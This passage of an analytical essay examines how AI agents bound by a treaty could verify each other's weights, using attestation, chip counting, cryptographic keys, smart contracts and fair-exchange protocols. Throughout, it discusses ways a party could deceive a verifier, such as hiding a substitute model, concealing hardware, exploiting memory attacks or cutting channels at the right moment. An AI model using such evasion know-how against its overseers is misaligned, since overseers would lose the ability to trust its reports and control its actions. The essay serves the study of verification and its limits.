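To raise this to 99%, B has to check about every 130 seconds on average. The time this takes depends on the method. The timing test for NVIDIA's A100 occupies the chip for about half a second, so running it that often would use about 0.4% of the chip's time, plus the time to hash W again. Filling an eight-GPU server with random data takes 44 minutes, so B could do that only occasionally.

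Continuous monitoring would stop an agent from running a second system or switching later, but it requires a permanent presence. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how states could enforce AI treaties. For data centres that inspectors already know about, they consider it sufficient to combine ongoing physical access, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the hardware switched off and verify that it stays off.

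Even then, B gets only a warning, which comes too late if A can launch its drones in ten minutes and B needs an hour to bring its troops back.

### Counting the computers

V needs a computer to do anything, and so does a dormant copy once activated. B could therefore try to account for every computer A could use. That includes the chips A owns, those it could rent or borrow from an ally, those it could hack, and new ones as they leave the factory.

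New chips are probably the easiest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building.

Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI uses public sources to look for large data centres, and the 13 American sites in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* hold about 15% of the world's AI computing power. But according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search starts from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, so its success is weak evidence that it would find sites someone is trying to hide.

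Satellites can find large sites without the owner's help, mainly by detecting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs become harder to detect as sites get smaller. The last row of this table adds the single server that V might need.

| H100 GPUs | Power | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers, which are rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
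| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | Nothing unusual |

In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records don't help much with small sites either, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 GPUs.

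These results apply to undisguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, though the upper end would be difficult. Baker and colleagues propose also using suppliers' records of specialised equipment and inspecting buildings for hidden rooms during construction, but they too expect well-hidden sites to escape detection.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a leading model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They found that power and cooling looked manageable but maintenance did not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. They concluded that underground or disguised sites on land are more likely.

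This is less reassuring for B, because A has already trained V and only has to run it. Microsoft left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. Those servers had no GPUs, but a small installation can clearly work for years without repairs.

### The chips that nobody can find

Sales records can show who bought a chip even if no satellite can see it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Even if B knows who owns a chip, B may not know which building it is in.

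Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape a government's controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Court cases and press investigations account for just under 300,000. Trade figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

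*Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate. In it, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed a treaty between the United States and China in July 2026. The group thinks inspectors with access to manufacturers' customer records could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

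That may be good enough for a treaty meant to slow the development of new AIs, but not for B, because 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, and V might need only two.

The count also becomes less useful every year. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, work that takes 10 megawatts today will take just under 1 megawatt in five years and about 90 kilowatts in ten. Hardware that now fills a site with cooling towers would then fit in a container. Better algorithms further reduce the power needed. Some models already run on gaming hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't count. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that deals of this kind become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

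Running an AI takes much less hardware than training one, so B's version of the problem is probably already past that point. Counting could stop A from secretly running millions of copies of V, but it can't rule out a single copy.

### A key that only one program can use

B could instead accept that V may exist and try to deny it any resources to act with. Freeman's procedure did this by moving everything A owned to a rebuilt machine. A more modest version covers only what a cryptographic key can control. A service that releases decryption keys only to attested programs works similarly.

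Suppose the treaty sets up a fund of $1 billion to rebuild the disputed region. A provides the money, and both sides want W alone to decide how to spend it. They keep the fund on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The serving program, P, then takes control of the money as follows:

1. P loads W and creates a private signing key in protected memory, and B checks the chip's report, just as it would for signed letters. This time, the matching public key also identifies a new account on the ledger.
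2. A moves $1 billion into the account, and B sees it arrive on the ledger.
3. When W decides on a payment, P signs it with the private key. The computers that maintain the ledger reject any payment without this signature.

If V orders a payment from another machine, it can't sign because it doesn't have the private key. If A restarts the first machine with V in place of W, the key is erased with the rest of the memory. The ledger checks the signature whenever money moves, so A can no longer exploit the time between B's inspection and the payment.

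P has to create the key itself, because if A created it and then loaded it into P, A could keep a copy for V. Existing accounts are harder to hand over because A already knows their passwords.

The key could also be lost in a power cut, which would lock up the money for good. P could send the key to a second attested machine that runs the same software, but each copy gives A another chance to steal it. The ledger could also return the money to A after a year without payments. But A could then get its money back by keeping the machine switched off for a year, so B would have to accept that risk in advance.

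The arrangement depends on the chip keeping its key secret. The memory attacks of 2025 extracted keys of this kind, and A owns the machine, so A could try the same attack. Even without the key, A could feed W false reports about which towns need rebuilding, so that W sends the money to companies V controls.

### Agents that already hold keys

An experiment called TEE_HEE gave an AI agent sole control of an Ethereum wallet and an account on the social network X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the developers locked themselves out. Creating the wallet's key inside an Intel TDX machine was simple. To take over the X account, the program first changed the password of an email account that had no recovery options. It then changed the X password, linked the X account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions. It requested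 an attestation report containing the X account's name only after finishing these steps, so the report was evidence that the takeover was complete.

The language model ran elsewhere, and the developers trusted an outside company, OpenRouter, to run the right one. The report could therefore show which program held the passwords but not which weights generated the text. The program was also designed to give the passwords back to a human administrator after seven days. After that, the report's signature would still be valid, but its description would no longer be true.

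Commercial products mostly aim to prevent theft. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* covers ways a user can protect an agent's key if an attacker takes over the server, starting with a TEE. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX promises that its *Agentic Wallet* keeps the key inside a TEE where even the company can't reach it. But users sign in by email, so V could presumably use such a wallet as easily as W. B needs the key to be tied to W's hash instead of a login.

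### Contracts that hold the money

A blockchain can also run small programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Every computer that maintains the ledger runs the same code, which anyone can read. For small programs, this comes close to the shared computer that ran both players' code in Tennenholtz's model.

W is far too large to run this way, but a contract could check a proof of inference instead. It would release money only if A supplied a proof that W had approved the payment. No machine would hold a secret key that A could steal. The contract would also have to fix W's input and random seed, because otherwise V could try thousands of prompts until W approved. Most of the proofs described earlier are tens of megabytes or more, which is probably too large for a whole network to check at every payment. Cryptographers can often shrink a proof by making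 a short proof that the long one is valid, so this problem may be temporary.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, examined what goes wrong when software agents rely on such contracts for real money. The computers that add transactions to the ledger receive them in advance and can insert their own just before them, a practice called front-running. If V controlled one of those computers, it could profit from W's payments before they took effect. The paper also notes that some methods for training cooperative agents assume access to the opponent's parameters. In practice, such agents would need proof that the opponent runs the parameters it reports. If a mediator supplied that proof, the opponent could bribe the mediator to lie.

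At the time, cryptographic proofs could handle only models about the size of GPT-2, so most real systems relied on monitoring and fines. A could similarly put down a deposit that it would lose if B caught it cheating. The paper warns that penalties work badly when a rare breach can bring an enormous gain, and it cites a loss of $20 million. A deposit of $1 billion wouldn't deter A from a surprise attack if A expected to gain much more than that from it.

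### A public register of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard way for AI agents to find and assess one another on Ethereum. It has three registers: one identifies agents, another collects ratings from their clients, and a third records independent checks of their work. To request a check, an agent names a validator and publishes a hash of the relevant data, and the validator replies with a score from 0 to 100. The validator could re-run the work, with a deposit it would lose for lying, or it could verify a cryptographic proof or rely on a TEE.

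B would need the third register, which isn't part of the official release. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the other two have been running since January 2026 and that the developers withdrew the third to rework it with TEE specialists.

The registered identity is also a poor substitute for a hash of the weights. It is a token that the owner can sell along with its good ratings. Singh notes that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so old ratings may describe a different system. If A earned a perfect record with W and then switched to V, the identity and the ratings would stay the same. The specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, states that it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

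### Powers that no key controls

Keys work well for money on a ledger because that money exists only there, and the ledger's rules apply to everyone. Other kinds of power are harder to tie to W.

| Power | Can A and B tie it to W? | What V could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Money on a public ledger | Yes, while the key stays secret | Spend money that A keeps elsewhere |
| Online accounts | Mostly, if the company running the service cooperates | Open new accounts |
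| Drones and missiles | Only if A can't replace the controls | Install controls that obey V |
| Factories | Only in part | Run the machines by hand or with new software |
| Knowledge | No | Use any plans or designs it has copied |
| Influence | No | Persuade people under another name |

Weapons are the most important case for B. A could fit its drones with locks that accept only orders signed by P. American nuclear weapons have had code locks since the 1960s, but those locks are meant to stop thieves and disobedient officers, not the government that owns the weapons. A owns its drones, so it could replace their locks in a workshop. To rely on the locks, B would have to help build every one, watch it afterwards and make sure that A had no drones without one, which would mean searching for hidden factories as well as hidden computers.

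## How much assurance is possible, and how much is needed, without a third party?

Locks, keys and ledgers help B only if B can trust the people and machines behind them. A and B may not know anyone they both trust, so it matters exactly which kinds of outside help they have to do without.

### What "no third party" can mean

A and B may have no referee to take part in their exchange. Online commerce often works without one. In "optimistic" contract signing, two companies swap signatures directly and call in an adjudicator only if something goes wrong. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, proved that in any such protocol that is fair and timely, a signer who waits for the other instead of calling the adjudicator gives the other an advantage. For a while, the other signer alone may be able to decide whether the contract takes effect. The adjudicator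 also needs the power to enforce a ruling. A court can make a company pay what it owes, but probably nobody has the authority to make A give back a province.

A stricter meaning of "without a third party" is that no outsider makes the hardware. This rules out ordinary attestation but still allows joint construction. It also allows proofs of inference, which B can check on a slow chip that it made itself.

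In the strictest sense, A and B would share no assumptions, whether about hash functions, physics or hidden cables. No method can be expected to meet that standard. Even when B re-runs a letter, it assumes that its own computer works properly, although A doesn't have to share that assumption.

### Why two parties can't toss a perfectly fair coin

Some limits come from the exchange of messages itself, so they apply however good the hardware is. The simplest limit concerns a coin toss, which A and B might use to decide whose goals get more weight in a joint successor.

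A and B could toss the coin using the same procedure as for a letter's random seed, with heads if their two random bits match. But A learns the result first and can refuse to open its commitment if it has lost. When A refuses to open its commitment for a seed, B can reject the letter, but the coin toss has to produce a result even if one side quits.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no protocol removes this problem. Suppose A and B exchange messages for r rounds and each ends with a bit, and that when both are honest their bits agree with probability 1/2 + ε. One of them can then cheat so that the other's bit has a bias of at least

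ε / (4r + 1),

where bias means how far the probability of heads is from 1/2. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bias is at least 1/(8r + 2). With 100 rounds, a cheat can therefore move the chance of one result from 50% to at least 50.12%.

The proof uses each party's fallback bit, which is the bit it would output if the other went silent. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so they agree half the time if each is fair. After the last message, they always agree. The probability that they agree therefore rises from 1/2 to 1 over 2r messages, so at some message it rises by at least 1/(4r). Around that message, one party's bit predicts the result better than the other's does. That party can use its own bit to decide whether to go silent now or one message later. It only has to run the honest program and choose when to stop, so no cryptographic assumption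 can prevent this attack.

Moran, Naor and Segev's *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* comes close to this limit with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4r − c), for some constant c. The protocol relies on oblivious transfer, a standard cryptographic tool, and picks a secret round. Before that round, A and B receive independent random bits. From then on, they receive the same bit. If one quits, the other keeps the last bit it received. A cheater who can't identify the secret round will usually quit too early, when the bits mean nothing, or too late, when both sides have the result. A and B can therefore get as close to a fair coin as they like by sending more messages, though they can't make it perfectly fair.

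### Exchanging proofs

A and B may each want proof about the other before committing. Computer scientists study this problem as fair exchange, in which two parties swap digital items such as a signature and a payment. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, defines strong fairness roughly to mean that if one party behaved correctly and the other has its item when the protocol ends, the first party also has the item it was promised.

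In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. Pagnia and colleagues summarise the argument. Suppose such a protocol exists and A has enough of B's item only after round n. B distrusts A, so it takes part in round n only if it obtained A's item in an earlier round. But then B could have stopped just before round n and left A without enough of B's item, so the protocol isn't fair. *On solving fair exchange and related distributed problems in Byzantine environments* shows that the problem remains even in synchronous systems, where delays have a known limit, unless there is an identified participant whom everyone can trust in advance.

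If A and B exchange proofs about their weights, the theorem rules out a guarantee that both get their proof or neither does. A can still prove something to B without asking for anything in return. A can also go first, if it can accept the risk that B never completes its own proof.

That risk depends on what the proof reveals. Once B has a copy of W, A can't take it back, and B might use it to predict A's moves or find ways to deceive A. A proof about weights that are already public reveals much less. A can also arrange for W to cooperate only with agents that have given a proof of their own, so B gains little by taking A's proof and withholding its own.

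The third party in the theorem could be a machine that A and B have built together, rather than an outsider. In the simplest protocol that Pagnia and colleagues describe, both sides send their items to a trustee, which checks and forwards them, and the machine could do this. It should stand on neutral ground, because A could cut both sides' cables if it were in A's building. Each side should have a separate cable, so that if A cuts its own, only A goes without its item.

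A dishonest party could also exploit the trustee's checks. If each side supplies a program to examine the other's item, A could write one that sends A a copy of B's weights and then reports a failed check. The trustee would cancel the exchange, but A would already have the weights. Pagnia and colleagues suggest running such programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks forbidden actions such as sending messages.

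### Proof with and without the verifier's consent

In 2009 Dai distinguished two kinds of proof by imagining a trustworthy device for each. The device for unilateral proof takes a text from the prover and passes it to the verifier, along with a 1 if the text is the prover's real code and a 0 if it isn't. The device for consensual proof takes a text from each party and gives both parties a 1 only if both texts match the prover's real code, so the prover can't prove anything unless the verifier takes part.

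Dai thought the bargaining scheme under discussion needed consensual proof to be possible and unilateral proof to be impossible. One reason may be that unilateral proof helps with threats. A could rewrite itself to demand nine tenths of the disputed region and fight for it otherwise, then prove to B that it had done so. B would have to choose between a tenth of the region and a war. If the proof required B's help, B could refuse. Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, likewise expects AIs to make believable promises more easily than believable threats, because the target of a threat has little interest in helping to verify it.

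Some methods need B's participation. B has to be present for joint construction and has to supply random numbers for an interactive proof of inference. But A can send B an attestation report or a non-interactive proof whether B wants it or not.

Another participant in the discussion objected that proof of either kind isn't enough without common knowledge, meaning that both sides know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose A really runs W, and W cooperates with any agent that has proved itself. B sends its proof and cooperates, but A has tampered with the incoming line, so W receives a garbled proof. W then treats B as a defector and defects, and A benefits even though W is exactly what A said it was.

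Dai answered that B could first ask W whether it considers B a defector. B knows W's code, so it knows that W will answer truthfully. The objector replied that A could then block the answer to that question or the next one.

This resembles the Two Generals problem, in which two armies must attack together but can communicate only through messengers the enemy may capture. However many confirmations they send, the sender of the last one never knows whether it arrived. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list argues in *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol* that fair commitment without a third party is impossible even if every message arrives.

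### Hiding the moment to cheat

Dai then proposed a protocol that aims for less than certainty. The two programs communicate over an encrypted channel. Their owners can cut the channel at any time but can't read, insert, delete or reorder messages.

1. One program sends a 1 or a 0, chosen at random.
2. From then on, each program answers every message with another 1 or 0. The number of 1s it has sent may never exceed the number it has received by more than one.
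3. A program that receives N 1s before a time limit treats the other as a cooperator. Otherwise, it treats the other as a defector.

To profit, A has to cut the channel after B's program has received its last required 1 but before A's own program has. The number of 0s along the way is random, so A can only guess when that moment comes. The uncertainty in the timing grows roughly with the square root of N, so A's chance of guessing correctly approaches zero as N grows, but making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many messages.

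*Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules*, by Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues, analyses a similar design. Each party has a tamper-proof module, and the modules trust one another, but their messages pass through computers whose owners may drop those messages. Even then, no algorithm guarantees fairness if half of the owners may cheat, so in a two-party exchange one potential cheater is enough to rule out a guarantee.

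Avoine and colleagues therefore had the modules exchange the items in secret, then send meaningless messages for a random number of rounds before the rounds that finalize the exchange. If an owner drops a message too early, the modules cancel the exchange and nobody gets anything. With an average of m meaningless rounds, an owner who cheats succeeds with probability at most 1/(m + 1). An average of 99 rounds lowers that limit to 1%, and an average of 999,999 lowers it to one in a million. At a tenth of a millisecond per round, 999,999 rounds would take under two minutes.

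A and B may need far fewer rounds to make cheating unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the payoff is 3 for honest cooperation, 4 for successful cheating and 1 for mutual defection. If cheating succeeds with probability u and otherwise leads to mutual defection, its average payoff is 1 + 3u. This exceeds 3 only if u is above 2/3, so an average of one meaningless round is enough to deter cheating, because it makes u at most 1/2. If the payoff for successful cheating were 1,001, u would have to be below 0.2%, which an average of 999 meaningless rounds would achieve.

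Both designs assume that each side already knows what the other's program or module is. They also need a place where a program can keep a secret from the machine's owner. If A can read the random choices from memory, as the 2025 attacks suggest it can, it can tell exactly when to cut the line.

### Splitting the trust

If A and B must trust others, they can at least avoid depending on any one of them. Moran and colleagues note that completely fair coin tosses are possible when most participants are honest and can broadcast to everyone. Suppose A and B ask five organisations to act together as trustee, and A has a 10% chance of corrupting each one, independently of the others. The probability that A corrupts a majority is about 0.9%.

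This reduces the need for trust in outsiders but doesn't remove it. If A and B are alone, an honest majority means both are honest. Adding copies of A and B doesn't help, because each side would still control half of the participants. Cleve extended the proof to this case, and *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) studies the limit for larger groups with any number of corrupted members.

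A and B can split some tasks between themselves without a third party. They can choose random numbers jointly, and each can check proofs with its own program, so they don't have to agree on a program that both trust.

B can also require A to pass several different checks, such as attestation on chips from rival makers and a proof of inference. If a dishonest A has a 10% chance of passing each of three checks, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of passing all three.

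The result is very different if the checks share a weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A has found one trick that defeats them all, and that other failures are independent. Each check still fails 10% of the time overall, but A now has a 5.3% chance of fooling two checks and a 5.01% chance of fooling three. Adding more checks can't reduce the chance below 5%.

Shared weaknesses are common here, as the attacks on both Intel's and AMD's chips showed. A hidden second system is a worse case, because three checks on the machine that writes A's letters are no more likely to reveal it than one check.

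Extra checks also reject more honest agents. If three checks each wrongly reject an honest A 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, A fails at least one of them about 14% of the time.

### How sure does B have to be?

B doesn't need certainty, only enough confidence to make the deal worth the risk. Compared with no deal, let B gain G if A is honest and lose L if A isn't. If B thinks A is honest with probability p, it expects to gain pG and lose (1 − p)L. It should accept when

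p > L / (G + L).

For G = 10 and L = 90, B needs to be more than 90% sure. Those values might describe a trade in which A could steal the goods. For G = 10 and L = 9,990, which might describe a disarmament deal that leaves B open to attack, B needs to be more than 99.9% sure.

How much closer a check brings B to this depends on what B believed beforehand. Suppose B initially thought that A was equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that an honest A always passes the check.

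| Checks | Chance that a dishonest A passes | B's confidence after a pass | Accept if L = 90? | Accept if L = 9,990? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90.9% | Yes | No |
| Three with a shared weakness | 5.01% | 95.2% | Yes | No |
| Three independent | 0.1% | 99.9001% | Yes | Only just |

If B began by giving A only a 10% chance of being honest, even three independent checks would raise its confidence to just 99.1%. That would be enough for the trade but not for the disarmament deal. (A's honesty isn't fixed in advance, of course. The harder the checks are to fool, the less reason A has to try.)

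An agent can also reasonably accept weaker evidence when its alternatives to a deal are worse. Suppose B expects to lose 90 from an arms race if there is no disarmament deal. An honest deal is then 100 better than no deal, and a false one is 9,900 worse, so B needs to be only 99% sure that the deal is honest.

A and B can also lower the stakes at any one time by carrying out the deal in steps, like the gradual handover to a joint successor. With 100 equal steps, B risks 99.9 at a time instead of 9,990. An honest deal still brings 10 in total, so the confidence B needs falls from 99.9% to about 91%. This works only if B notices a betrayal immediately and no single step exposes it to a much larger loss. Leskelä warns that when the stakes rise over time, most agents would rather be honest early on, whatever they plan to do later. Honesty in the first 99 steps is therefore weak evidence that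 an agent will be honest in the hundredth if that step decides a war.

### Can it be done?

Dai and Freeman thought that AIs could enforce agreements without courts. Dai claimed only that a machine the AIs built together could enforce an agreement once they had reached it. They would still have to bargain over its terms.

The question came up again in an August 2023 debate, where George Hotz, a well-known hacker, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed over whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. According to *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, Yudkowsky argued that such AIs would have strong reasons to find a solution and would be clever enough to do so.

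In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023) is 99% sure that this is impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time. He argues that the known results cover "modal agents", simple programs that act on what they can prove about each other, and that practical AIs couldn't prove such things. This is only partly right, because later work, including the paper by Critch and colleagues, covers programs with limited computing power. He also argues that source code is the last thing a negotiator should give an opponent. Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed machines reduce that problem, but B still needs to know how W behaves, and it can hardly learn that from a hash.

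Other sceptics doubt that anyone could authenticate the code. One commenter on the summary calls authentication the crux and suspects that it has no practical solution. Another, commenting on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, describes how an altered AI could keep an unaltered copy of itself in a sealed compartment and use the copy to answer questions, just as A could use W to answer and V to make decisions. This commenter thinks secure hardware could help, but that humans or some other third party would have to supply it.

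A participant in both discussions suggests that each AI write a separate program to negotiate for it and submit that program to a common arena. The programs would analyse each other there, and the AIs would learn only the verdict. The AIs' own code could stay secret and impossible to understand. Each AI would have a reason to submit a program that is easy to analyse, since opponents would be more willing to cooperate with it.

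This answers Hotz's worry about handing over source code. The sceptic replied that each AI would send a negotiator that didn't know the AI's true plans, collect as many concessions as possible and break the deal later. The proposal's supporter conceded that it depends on each side expecting the other to respect the verdict, and didn't claim to have shown that they would. The arena lets B verify what A's negotiator is, but B also has to know that the negotiator controls A's drones.

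Another commenter suggested using a timing test to create a trusted machine from ordinary chips. One AI writes a program that can finish in ten seconds only if it runs directly on a known chip. As it runs, the program creates a secret and uses it to set up an encrypted connection. If the connection arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the chip would take 20, the AI can infer that the program ran on the real chip. The commenter acknowledges that this, like other timing tests, fails if the other side has secretly made a faster simulator or a chip with a back door.

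Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni took no side in 2022 on whether proving or faking would gain the advantage.

Leskelä expects every approach to have serious drawbacks. Agents could combine methods to cover one another's weaknesses, but this works less well when the main weakness is cost. They could also jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, which would judge whether each agent meant to keep its promises. It is unclear how much more computing power the arbitrator would need. Leskelä points out that people still mostly don't understand a worm with 302 neurons. A reader objected that researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI could hand over all its weights.

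Even if the arbitrator worked, it might cost more than the agreements were worth. If an honest deal would bring A and B a total of 20, they would have no reason to spend 25 on proving it honest.
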